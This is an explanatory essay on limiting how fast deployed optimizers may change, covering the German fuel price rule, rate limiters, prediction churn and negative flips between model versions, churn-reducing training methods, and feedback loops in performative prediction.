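# Limiting how fast an AI optimizer may change systems that humans rely on

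## What a limit on the speed of change is, and the reasons given for one

A limit on the speed of change restricts how often, how far, or for how many people at once an automated system may change what it does. Petrol prices illustrate the problem behind such rules. Before April 2026, an average German petrol station changed its prices 20 to 22 times a day, more often than any driver could follow. The economic study *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* reports more than 20 changes a day. The figure of 22 comes from the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung von Kraftstoffpreisen* (2026), the bill for the law that now restricts the practice. At 22 changes a day, a price lasts about 65 minutes on average, and a driver who fills up once a fortnight pays one of the roughly 300 prices set in that time.

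The same mismatch can arise with software that ranks feeds, answers questions or rewrites other software. We call any such system an optimizer, meaning a deployed system that repeatedly adjusts its outputs or itself to raise a score such as profit, clicks or accuracy.

An optimizer's outputs, rules or goal can change. If it sets fuel prices, its outputs change when the price at the pump goes from 1.79 to 1.83 euros. Its rules change when the operator installs a new version of the pricing model, which may set a different price for the same station with the same costs and traffic. A video feed's goal changes when it starts ranking clips by expected viewing time instead of expected clicks.

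A limit has to name which of these it covers, because limiting one leaves the others free to change. A station that keeps to one price rise a day can replace its pricing software overnight. A feed whose rules have not changed for a year still shows new posts every hour, as its users want. The rules also include more than the model, so a promise to freeze the model still allows other changes to them. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026), a philosophical paper on how updates affect users, includes changes to data pipelines, thresholds and interfaces, since any of these can alter an output or how a user ought to read it.

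### What a limit can restrict

A frequency cap restricts how many times something may change in a given period. A limit of one price change a day is a frequency cap, but it would still let the price double in a single change. A step cap restricts how far something may move in one change. With a step cap of 2 cents and 22 changes a day, a price can still climb 44 cents in a day. Even with both caps, at 2 cents once a day, the price can drift 60 cents in a month. A cumulative cap limits this drift by restricting the total distance from a fixed reference point, such as the price on the first of the month, over a longer period.

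How far a value ends up from a reference point is different from how much it moved in total. In its analysis *12h-Spritpreis-Regel*, the price portal benzinpreis.de added up every price change at about 14,000 German fuel stations over eleven working days. The average station raised its price by a total of 31.7 cents a day and cut it by 29.5 cents, which is about 61 cents of movement for a net change of about 2 cents. A cumulative cap that compared only each day's closing price with the previous day's would have counted almost none of that movement.

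Reach, which engineers call blast radius, is the share of users or machines that a change affects at once. An operator can limit reach by giving the new version to one user in a hundred before the rest. The drawback is that, for a while, two copies of what looks like the same product behave differently. Ferrario and Hatherley mention this kind of variation between sites, and uneven update schedules are one of its causes.

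Any of these caps can also apply in only one direction. The German law, for example, allows one price increase a day, at noon, but does not limit price cuts.

### The step cap in numbers

Control engineers know the step cap as a rate limiter. MathWorks' *Rate Limiter*, the manual page for a component of the simulation program Simulink, defines it through the rate of change per unit of time. With equal time steps the definition comes down to one line:

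$$\text{new value} = \text{old value} + \text{clip}(\text{desired value} - \text{old value},\ -R,\ +R)$$

The desired value is what the optimizer would choose without the limit, and *R* is the largest permitted step. The clip function leaves a move unchanged if it lies between −*R* and +*R*, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer bound. For example, a price starts at 100, with *R* = 4. Costs rise sharply, so the desired price is 110 for three steps, and then costs fall and the desired price drops to 101.

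| Step | Desired value | Desired move | Permitted move | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | +10 | +4 | 104 |
| 2 | 110 | +6 | +4 | 108 |
| 3 | 110 | +2 | +2 | 110 |
| 4 | 101 | −9 | −4 | 106 |
| 5 | 101 | −5 | −4 | 102 |

The capped price moves toward its target at a fixed rate until the two meet. Plexim's *Rate Limiter*, the manual page for a similar component, describes the same behaviour. With an *R* of 4, a jump of 10 takes three steps. The buyer pays less than the software's target price in steps 1 and 2. In steps 4 and 5 the buyer pays more than the target, because a symmetric cap delays price cuts as much as price rises. MathWorks provides separate settings for rising and falling values, and with no limit on falls the price would have dropped straight to 101 in step 4.

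The formula requires a way to measure the size of a change. This is straightforward for prices, but a new version of a language model has no built-in measure of its distance from the old one. It needs a proxy such as churn, the share of cases in which the two versions give different outputs.

### Four reasons for a limit

One reason to limit the speed of change is to give people time to notice harm and undo it. Suppose a pharmacy's software begins to suggest a wrong dose after a change on Monday, then changes again on Tuesday and Wednesday. A pharmacist who spots the error on Thursday has three changes to suspect. If the software changed only once a fortnight, the pharmacist would have one change to suspect and could fix the problem by restoring the previous version.

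*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, uses the term control lag for the general condition and states it as an inequality:

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

The left side of the inequality is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and the right side is the time people need to assess those changes and put an adequate response in place. The inequality is only a warning sign because, according to the paper, an existing restriction may already cover the change, the operator can postpone deployment, and the size of the changes matters as well as their frequency.

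In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) prove a theorem based on a related idea. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it cannot scale back down. People learn about the technology both from wider use and from waiting, since some side effects appear only with time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is biased towards expansion because it receives an outsized share of the gains or does not bear all of the harm. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or how strong its bias is.

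Under those conditions, the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from a cap on how far the technology may scale in each period. The cap is set at the scale the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, and it changes as new information arrives. The proof depends on showing that society does at least as well when a firm stays below the cap as it would at the cap. This holds because a firm biased towards expansion would hold back only if waiting might bring useful information. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the moving cap is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway.

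The argument depends heavily on irreversibility. It applies to a rollout that people cannot easily undo, so it is more about reach than outputs. It has little bearing on a price that can come back down within the hour.

People also need time to relearn a tool. A driver who knows that the satnav underestimates how long the tunnel takes at rush hour leaves ten minutes earlier than it suggests. If an unannounced update corrects the estimate, a driver who keeps this habit gets to work ten minutes early every day.

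The update in that example was an improvement, but it still had a downside for the driver. Ferrario and Hatherley build on this point, arguing that users gradually learn when to trust a system and how to read its warnings, and that an update can make this knowledge out of date without any sign. They adopt the existing term "update opacity" for cases where the same input gives a different output than before and even an expert user cannot explain why. Release notes may not help, since a clinician in the middle of acute care has no time to read them. Ferrario and Hatherley still propose telling users about changes, but only the ones that matter to each user, because notice of every change would overwhelm people with trivia. The need to relearn a system is therefore a reason for a speed limit only where telling people about changes is not enough.

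A third reason is feedback. A navigation app that sends every driver down the same quiet street fills that street, detects the jam and sends everyone back to the main road. If it rerouted a tenth of the drivers at a time, it could find a stable split between the two roads.

The problem in such cases is that the optimizer learns from data that its own last change produced. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022), a survey of case studies, lists feedback loops among the problems of monitoring a model in use. Smaller steps give the system time to settle before the next measurement. But a limiter also makes the output lag behind its target, and lag inside a feedback loop can make swings larger as well as smaller.

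A limit on the speed of change also helps people plan. A couple who see a train fare of 40 euros at breakfast may want to compare calendars at lunch before buying. If the fare changes every hour, they must either buy at once or risk paying more.

This reason applies even when nothing harmful or mistaken happens and each new fare is fair. The German bill is based largely on it. Drivers had complained for years that the price on their comparison app had changed by the time they reached the pump, and the bill's stated aim is to keep the price from rising while they are on the way. When the Bundeskartellamt (2025) presented its inquiry into refineries and fuel wholesale, Andreas Mundt, president of the German cartel office, had also complained that frequent changes made it harder for consumers to compare prices and to adjust when they refuel. Only unwelcome changes need to be limited to help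 people plan, which is why the law does not restrict price cuts.

The four reasons support different limits, so a single "speed" setting cannot satisfy them all. People who have to relearn a tool are better off with one bundled change a year than with fifty small ones, but fifty small changes, spaced out, are better for finding the cause of a fault or stabilizing a feedback loop.

### The case against

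A cap delays good changes along with bad ones. If an operator may update once a week and finds a dangerous fault the day after an update, users live with the fault for six more days. An exemption for repairs helps, but then someone must decide what counts as a repair, and operators will be tempted to call improvements repairs. Stopping updates entirely also does harm, because a fixed model fits the world less and less well as the world changes. Ferrario and Hatherley reject a halt for this reason, even though they worry about updates.

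The harm from delaying updates depends on how fast the world changes. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports a simulation in which people and an AI system learn from one another about a changing environment. Beyond a certain frequency, updating the AI more often hardly improved the population's overall understanding, and that frequency depended on how fast the environment changed. A limit on update frequency may therefore do almost no harm in a slow-moving field. The simulation leaves out any disruption that updates cause to the people working with the system, so it probably overstates the benefit of frequent updates.

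The limit is harder to defend after a shock. In step 1 of the worked example, the price is 6 below the level that the new costs call for, and the seller bears the difference. A seller who expects this can charge more from the start. The German bill does not rule out that companies will add a risk premium to make up for their lost freedom to raise prices. It also lets the government suspend the rule by decree, with parliament's consent. Letting the authorities suspend a limit in an emergency partly answers the objection, but the limit then protects people least when prices or systems are changing fastest.

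A speed limit can also put a firm at a disadvantage against rivals that are not bound by it. If a shop may reprice only once a day, competitors can undercut it a minute later, knowing that it cannot respond until the next day. A developer who waits three months between versions may lose customers to one who does not wait, and the public then gets the faster developer's product anyway. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorem does not address this problem, because their model contains only one firm. A limit that binds a whole market removes the disadvantage within that market, but not against competitors abroad.

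Finally, under a frequency cap with no step cap, the changes held back pile up and may arrive as one large jump. Newswav's *Germany sees record swings in fuel prices under new rules* reports that the motoring association ADAC found record gaps between the day's highest and lowest fuel price after the German rule began, though fuel prices as a whole were rising at the time. In software, the jump is a release with, say, thirty changes, any of which could be the cause if something breaks. This defeats the first reason for having a limit. Adding a step cap prevents the jump but makes repairs take longer.

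Much of the disagreement over caps comes down to how long people take to notice that a change has done harm (the detection time) and how long the system can stay as it is before it no longer fits current conditions. A cap is of little use when both times are short, as with the price of a perishable good, but the case for one is strong when harm takes months to show and the task hardly changes from year to year. Any calculation of a safe limit has to start from the detection time.

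### The kinds of evidence

Laws are the easiest evidence to find. They show that a legislator can write an enforceable limit, with a number, a fine and an exception, but not whether the limit does any good. Natural experiments are better evidence of that, because researchers can compare behaviour before and after a rule takes effect on a known date. The German rule is one, but it began during a war-driven surge in oil prices, and it capped outputs, so its lessons apply to model versions only by analogy. Incidents in which a fast change went wrong show in detail how the harm came about. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody reports the thousands of quick changes that hurt no one. Theory, from control engineering to economics, can be used to work out the conditions under which a cap helps, but someone then has to find out whether a given optimizer meets them.

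## Measuring how much an update changes for users

Developers usually judge a new version of a model by its average accuracy, which does not show how many individual answers have changed. Suppose a bank uses a model to decide whether each card payment is fraudulent. Out of the same 100 payments, the old version is right on 90 and the new one on 92. The update could have changed as few as two answers, if it only corrected two old mistakes, or as many as 18, if it corrected all ten and made eight new ones.

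| Payments out of 100 | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions right | 90 | 82 |
| Old right, new wrong | 0 | 8 |
| Old wrong, new right | 2 | 10 |
| Both versions wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Answers that change | 2 | 18 |

The bank can report the same two-point improvement in both cases, but in the worst case some customers will find that a shop refuses a card it accepted last week.

### Churn and negative flips

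Churn counts every answer that changes, while the negative flip rate counts only the cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Both are shares of all cases. For *N* test cases, where $y_i$ is the correct answer to case $x_i$ and the bracket counts 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{churn} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{old}(x_i) \neq \text{new}(x_i)]$$

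$$\text{negative flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{old}(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } \text{new}(x_i) \neq y_i]$$

In the bank's case, churn can range from 2% to 18%, and the negative flip rate from 0% to 8%. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one version is right whenever the two differ, so churn equals twice the negative flip rate plus the gain in accuracy.

Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues prove in *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) that churn cannot exceed the sum of the two versions' error rates, which is 18% here (10% plus 8%). Two versions that are each wrong on 1% of cases can differ on at most 2%. An update from one nearly perfect model to another therefore cannot change many answers, even if nobody tries to limit churn.

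When a question has more than two possible answers, an update can also replace one mistake with another. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg, 2023) treats such changes as benign. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, disagrees because users may have found ways to cope with a familiar mistake. For example, a translator whose software always gets a product name wrong in the same way can fix it with search-and-replace, but this stops working if an update changes the error.

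Churn is easier to measure than negative flips because it doesn't require knowing the right answers. Anyone who can send the same inputs to both versions can count the differences, including outsiders who test a model service.

That labelling work was one reason Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, wanted to reduce churn. They considered an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 91%. If churn is 1%, every changed answer is an improvement, and checking ten of them is enough to show that the new version is better. If churn is 19%, improvements and new mistakes nearly cancel out, and someone has to check almost 1,000. High churn makes it harder to find out whether the update was worth making.

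### What users have learned about the old version

A negative flip does most damage where the user has stopped checking. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed measuring this risk as the compatibility of an update with users' experience. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right:

$$C(\text{old}, \text{new}) = \frac{\text{number of cases both versions get right}}{\text{number of cases the old version gets right}}$$

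A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. The bank's update would score between 82/90, or about 0.91, and 1.

The workshop paper *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes an online game built to test whether compatibility matters to people. Workers from the online marketplace Mechanical Turk each saw a series of 150 box-like objects and had to label each one as defective or not, with advice from an AI called Marvin.

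Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Accepting a right recommendation earned 4 cents, and accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents. Workers could also press a "compute" button, which always gave the right label but earned nothing. A worker who accepted every recommendation would break even on average, so workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin went wrong, for instance on blue squares. The researchers generated the true labels at random, so nobody could become good at the task itself.

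After 75 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group, the pattern of errors stayed the same. For a second group, Marvin erred on only part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, so workers could still trust it wherever they had learned to. The third group received an incompatible update, which made Marvin err on objects it had previously labelled correctly. Compatible updates raised the joint score of worker and AI. The incompatible update lowered it below the score of workers who had received no update, until the affected workers learned the new pattern.

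Under these payments, a better adviser can leave people worse off. A worker who knows the old pattern perfectly accepts 80 recommendations in 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose all 15 of the new version's errors fall on objects where this worker trusts the adviser. If the worker keeps to the old rule, 65 accepted recommendations are right and 15 are wrong, so the worker earns 20 cents. In this extreme case, someone who had learned nothing about the system and accepted every recommendation would do better, earning a dollar.

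The size of the loss depends on the penalty, which Bansal and colleagues set at four times the reward to imitate high-stakes work. Unlike the players, a doctor or a judge can also spot some bad advice without knowing the system's habits. The experiment is good evidence that incompatible updates can cancel out a gain in accuracy, but it did not measure how often this happens at work.

Bansal and colleagues also measured compatibility on real data about reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained one model on 200 examples and its successor on 5,000. The successors were better on average at telling the two outcomes apart, but compatibility was often low. For one type of model that predicted deaths in hospital, the score was 0.40, meaning the successor was wrong on 60% of the cases the old version had got right. The low score partly reflects the increase from 200 examples to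 5,000, which is a much bigger change than most updates.

### Equally accurate models that disagree about individuals

Some churn is unrelated to improvement, because training a neural network involves chance, for example in the starting values and the order of the examples. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) uses the term "prediction churn" even for the differences that appear when a developer retrains the same network without changing anything. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) adds that developers cannot simply remove the causes of this churn, because many of them are crucial to good performance. It also proves that the predictions from two training runs are less likely to differ on a case when both are high-confidence.

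For most tasks, many models have nearly the same average accuracy but give different results in borderline cases. Watson-Daniels and colleagues give the example of a bank that uses a model to approve a loan applicant, then updates the model and rejects the same applicant. The applicant's finances need not have changed, and another equally accurate model might have approved the loan.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how many predictions change when a model is updated, using neural networks trained on credit and mortgage data. They simulated a large update by training on half of the data and then on all of it, and a small update by starting with 95% of the data. On the credit data, the large update changed 5.0% of the predictions and the small one 2.9%. On the mortgage data, the figures were 4.2% and 0.7%. The networks' overall performance hardly changed. At the rate of the small credit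 update, 2,900 of a lender's 100,000 applicants would get a different prediction, with almost no gain in accuracy.

A lender can find many of these people in advance by training several equally good models on today's data and looking for applicants who get different predictions from different models. On the credit data, this method flagged 85% of the cases that the small update later changed, but only 47% of those that the large update changed. The lender could send the flagged applications to a human, or at least avoid reversing a decision solely because the model was updated.

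### Training a new version to stay close to the old one

The simplest way to reduce churn is to have the new model learn partly from the old model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The developer runs the old model on every training example, mixes its output with the correct label, and trains the new model on the mixture:

$$\text{target} = \lambda \cdot \text{correct label} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{old model's output}$$

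Suppose a borrower repaid a loan, which counts as 1, and the old model had put the chance of repayment at 0.7. With λ = 0.6, the new model trains towards 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88. A smaller λ keeps the new model closer to the old one, but also makes it learn less from the data.

Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues prove in *Churn Reduction via Distillation* (2021) that this is equivalent to training the most accurate model whose churn stays under a fixed limit. Each limit corresponds to some value of λ. In practice, the developer trains one model for each of several values and keeps the most accurate one that stays within the limit.

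The result gives developers something close to a step cap for models. But it limits only the average difference between the two versions' predicted probabilities, so an individual answer can still flip. Drift is also possible, as under any step cap. Ten updates with 3% churn each can leave up to 30% of answers different from those of the first version.

Cormier and colleagues had already mixed labels with old outputs in 2016, but only where the old model agreed with the label. Where it was wrong, they kept the label and reduced its strength. Jiang and colleagues found that this method worked considerably worse than plain distillation. One reason is that it ignores how wrong the old model was. If the old model gave 51% to the wrong answer, its output still contained useful information about a close call.

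Cormier and colleagues also prepared the first version for later updates by training a chain of 30 models. They trained each model on a random 80% of the examples, with a few input features missing, and used the previous model as a guide. The developer does this extra training only once, before the first launch.

Developers can also give extra weight to cases the old model got right. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty to the training score so that an error on such a case counts 1 + λ times, where λ is now the size of the penalty. With λ = 1, a new error on one of these cases counts twice as much as a repeat of an old mistake. In their tests on the three real datasets, moderate penalties made updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably.

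Ensembles reduce churn by averaging the outputs of several models, which evens out random differences between training runs. An ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and run. Adam and colleagues also point out that the old version must be an ensemble too, so the method doesn't help when updating a single model already in use.

Codistillation, a variant that uses less compute, trains two copies of a model side by side, has each learn from the other's predictions, and keeps only one. In the 2018 paper on online distillation, this reduced the differences between repeated training runs by 35%, about as much as an ensemble of two, without increasing the compute needed to run the model.

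Echterhoff and colleagues at Apple adapted distillation to language models in 2024. Companies often fit a general model to one task by adding a small set of trained weights, called an adapter, which they have to retrain when the general model changes. The Apple method starts from the retrained adapter and trains it further, one word fragment at a time. The adapter learns from the new model's probabilities when it predicts the right fragment and from the old model's when it doesn't. The aim is for any mistakes the new version makes to be ones users expect.

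| Update and test | Old accuracy | New accuracy, normal training | New accuracy, Apple method | Negative flips, normal training | Negative flips, Apple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, choosing how a text continues | 72.7% | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, choosing how a text continues | 69.8% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 30.0% | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
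| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4% | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The first row shows that average accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Normal training raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, but about a tenth of all answers went from right to wrong and another tenth went from wrong to right. The Apple method reduced the number that went from right to wrong by 41% and also raised accuracy, perhaps because the adapter combined knowledge from the two models.

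In the last row, the old model could solve almost nothing. Learning from it lowered accuracy by three points and prevented hardly any flips. The method therefore suits frequent small updates better than a jump to a much stronger model. Echterhoff and colleagues also warn that the method could pass on the old model's biases, but they did not test this.

All these methods try to make one model both new and consistent. Adam and colleagues argue that this has a natural limit, because a network forgets some right answers even during a single training run. They cite a finding that, of the 50,000 images in a standard training set, only about 15,000 stayed correctly classified after the network first got them right.

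They propose keeping both versions instead and, for each case, using the new version's answer only if it is more confident than the old one. This cannot add negative flips, since every answer comes from one of the two versions. If both models' confidence is accurate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, the combination is also at least as accurate as the new version alone. The operator has to run both models for every case.

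### Language models and the fallback to an old version

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) measured negative flips in real language model releases. They compared five pairs of successive versions from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights. Each model answered the same questions from six multiple-choice, mathematics and programming tests. The researchers removed randomness from the models' choice of words so that chance could not cause a flip.

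They give the flip rate as a share of the old version's right answers, which makes it one minus the compatibility score.

| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Old right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 | 29.3% (365 of 1,245) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 29.1% (277 of 951) |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | MMLU-Pro | +14.2 | 24.7% (217 of 880) |
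| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 | 2.6% (31 of 1,196) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | MATH (harder mathematics) | +1.8 | 55.2% (248 of 449) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 | 12.0% (15 of 125) |

The rates on multiple-choice tests probably overstate the harm to users. The models had to answer without working through the question, and the older Qwen version got only about 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions right. Some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses, which no update could be expected to preserve. The flips on this test were concentrated among questions where the old model had low confidence. The update made few right answers wrong where the old model was strong, as Qwen 2.5 was at school mathematics. These models are also much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the percentages do not apply directly to those models.

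An operator who could predict the flips could send the risky requests to the old version and the rest to the new one. Sheng and Lu tested several warning signals, including the new model's confidence in its answer and likelihood drift, which compares the probabilities the two versions assign to the same text. They scored each signal by how often it ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen case that did not flip, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

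Confidence worked best on multiple choice, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro. But those scores cover only questions that the old version had answered correctly, and an operator does not know which those are. On all questions, the scores were 0.59 to 0.63. Likelihood drift and similar comparisons helped more often on harder mathematics and on programming, where a model can be fully confident in a fluent program that fails the test. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining several rarely beat the best single one.

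Sheng and Lu then tried the fallback on three combinations of update and test, sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. Choosing 10% of requests at random would catch about 10% of the flips.

- For Qwen 2 to 2.5 on school mathematics, confidence caught 40.0% of the flips and a comparison of the two versions caught 26.7%. With the comparison as the trigger, overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points.
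- For Llama 3 to 3.1 on MBPP, a programming test, likelihood drift caught 30.8% and confidence 15.4%. Accuracy with likelihood drift did not change, because the fallback gave up as many right answers from the new version as it repaired.
- For Gemma 1.1 to 2 on HumanEval, a comparison of the two versions caught 29.4% and confidence caught none. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

The only clear gain, in the Gemma update, is about three of the 164 programming problems. Sheng and Lu picked the signals after seeing the results, but an operator would have to choose one beforehand, using separate test data for each update. The comparisons also take a lot of compute, because the old model must process every request before the operator knows which 10% to send back to it. Customers who use a closed model through a provider's service cannot set up this fallback themselves, because the signals require access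 to the model's internal values.

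## What slower updates do to stability and to learning

When a navigation app forecasts a short trip over a bridge, more drivers choose the bridge and the trip takes longer. Whether slower updates stabilize such a feedback loop depends on how strongly people respond and in which direction.

### Smaller steps in a feedback loop

Suppose the app publishes one forecast for the bridge each day. At a forecast of 30 minutes, just enough drivers take the bridge to make the trip last 30 minutes. That forecast is the balance point, and the error is the distance between the published forecast and the balance point. For every minute the forecast rises above 30, the actual time changes by *s* minutes. If *s* is −1.5, a forecast of 35 leads so many drivers to avoid the bridge that the trip takes only 22.5 minutes.

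Overnight, the app moves its forecast a fraction *h* of the way towards the time it measured. With *h* = 1 it adopts the measured time, and with *h* = 0.5 it goes halfway. The measured time lies *s* times the old error away from the balance point, so

$$\text{new error} = \text{old error} + h\,(s \cdot \text{old error} - \text{old error}) = [1 + h(s-1)] \cdot \text{old error}$$

The error shrinks only if the number in the square brackets lies between −1 and 1. For *s* = −1.5, that number is 1 − 2.5*h*. Full steps (*h* = 1) multiply the error by −1.5, so the forecast overshoots further every day. Half steps (*h* = 0.5) multiply it by −0.25, and the forecast settles within days. The threshold is *h* = 0.8, where the error keeps its size and changes sign each day. The best choice is *h* = 0.4, which removes the error in one step. Smaller steps still shrink the error without overshooting, but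 they take longer.

| Day | Full steps | Half steps | Full steps, at most 2 minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 28.8 | 33 |
| 3 | 41.3 | 30.3 | 31 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 29.9 | 29 |
| 5 | 55.3 | 30.0 | 31 |

Smaller steps do not help when people's response reinforces the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to applicants it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. If the balance point is a default rate of 10% and *s* is 1.5, a forecast of 12% leads to a default rate of 13%, and the next forecast is higher still.

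The multiplier is now 1 + 0.5*h*, which is above 1 for every positive *h*, so smaller steps only delay the error's growth. The error grows tenfold after 6 full steps, 11 half steps or 48 steps of one tenth. A real default rate cannot pass 100%, so the growth must eventually stop, but it may stop at a level that nobody wanted.

If drivers react to a new forecast at once, updating less often changes even less. When the app updates once a week, its forecasts follow the same sequence as before, spread over weeks instead of days. If drivers react a day late, the threshold for daily updates falls from *h* = 0.8 to about 0.67, because the app keeps correcting an error before the effect of its last correction has shown. Updating every second day, and measuring on the second of those days, restores the threshold of 0.8. A cap on update frequency can therefore stabilize a loop if it gives slow reactions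 time to appear. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 result of this kind, in which separating the pace of model updates from the pace of people's reactions helped to stabilize learning.

### A hard cap on each step

A step cap limits large moves and leaves small ones unchanged, so it works differently from a smaller *h*. The last column of the table shows full steps with a cap *R* of 2 minutes. The forecast comes down to 31 and then alternates between 29 and 31 indefinitely. At 31, the measured time is 28.5, so a full step would lower the forecast by 2.5 minutes, but the cap allows only 2. At 29, the same thing happens in the other direction.

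The result is a lasting swing of width *R*. A tighter cap narrows the swing but does not remove it, because very small errors still grow until they reach the cap again. A swing of 2 minutes hardly matters to drivers, whereas the uncapped forecasts are 42 minutes apart by days 4 and 5. Combining the cap with half steps removes the swing too, and the forecast goes from 35 to 33, 31, 29.75 and 30.06.

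In the bank's case, a cap turns exponential growth into linear growth. With a limit of one percentage point per update, the forecast climbs from 12% to 20% in eight updates. Without a limit, it would reach 61%. The capped forecast still rises indefinitely unless there is also a cumulative cap, but its rise over a given time is at most *R* times the number of updates, which can be calculated without knowing *s*.

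### Models that change their own training data

Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning from single numbers to whole models. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Once a model is in use, it affects the data that people generate. The operator then retrains on that data, which adjusts the model's parameters and changes the data again. A model is stable if retraining on the data that results from its use leaves it unchanged.

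Three constants determine whether repeated retraining is sure to reach a stable model:

- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data react. When the parameters move by a distance of 1, the data move by at most ε. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that points must travel to turn one set into the other.
- The smoothness β measures how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the model. Formally, it bounds how fast the slope of the loss (the error score that training minimizes) changes when the data or the parameters change.
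- The strong convexity γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on all sides of the best model, so the data hold the model firmly in place.

Retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bridge example, with squared error as the loss, β and γ are both 1, so the ratio is the size of *s*. Cutting the distance to a hundredth takes at most seven retrainings if the ratio is 0.5 and at most 44 if it is 0.9.

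Waiting longer between full retrainings does not change this condition. The theorem assumes that each retraining uses unlimited data from the current model, so a longer wait can only bring a real retraining closer to that ideal. None of the three constants depends on time, and Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data. At a ratio of 0.9, an operator who retrains monthly instead of weekly still needs 44 retrainings, which take 44 months instead of 44 weeks. A loop that diverges under weekly retraining also diverges under monthly retraining, but takes longer to do so.

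Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, repeats the warning. Retraining can fail when the response jumps suddenly, as in this simplified version of an example from the 2020 paper. A school gives extra help to a class if it predicts that fewer than half of the pupils will graduate. All of them graduate with help and none without it. If the school forecasts 100%, it gives no help, so nobody graduates and the next forecast is 0%. Everyone then gets help and graduates, and the forecast returns to 100%. The forecasts never settle, however long the school waits between them.

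The condition guarantees convergence, but a loop that does not meet it may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit-scoring model on a real dataset of 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled in a few rounds when applicants changed little and failed to settle when they changed a lot. Because the applicants' reactions were simulated, the results do not show how strong the feedback is at an actual bank.

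### Frequent and infrequent releases

Operators can release each new version before fitting it fully. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two schedules for doing this. Under "greedy" deployment, the operator adjusts the model slightly after every data point and releases it each time. Under "lazy" deployment, the operator makes many such adjustments before each release. Both schedules converge to the stable model when ε is below γ/β.

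Ignoring constants, the greedy schedule needs about 100 releases and 100 data points to bring the expected squared error down to 0.01. A lazy schedule that collects *k*² data points before its *k*-th release needs only about 10 releases, but it uses 385 data points. The lazy schedule is better if data are plentiful and each release forces users to adapt.

Whether greedy or lazy deployment learns faster from the same data depends on the strength of the feedback. In the experiments of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, greedy deployment did better when people reacted weakly, since there was little reason to hold back an improvement. When people reacted strongly, lazy deployment learned faster. It did clearly better in the credit simulator even with the feedback strength, ε, set at 100, thousands of times the limit of about 0.01 below which convergence is guaranteed. With strong feedback, a small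 adjustment moves the target almost as far as it moves the model, so frequent releases make little progress.

This supports infrequent releases only when the alternative is very small, frequent ones. An operator who already retrains fully each time gains nothing from waiting longer.

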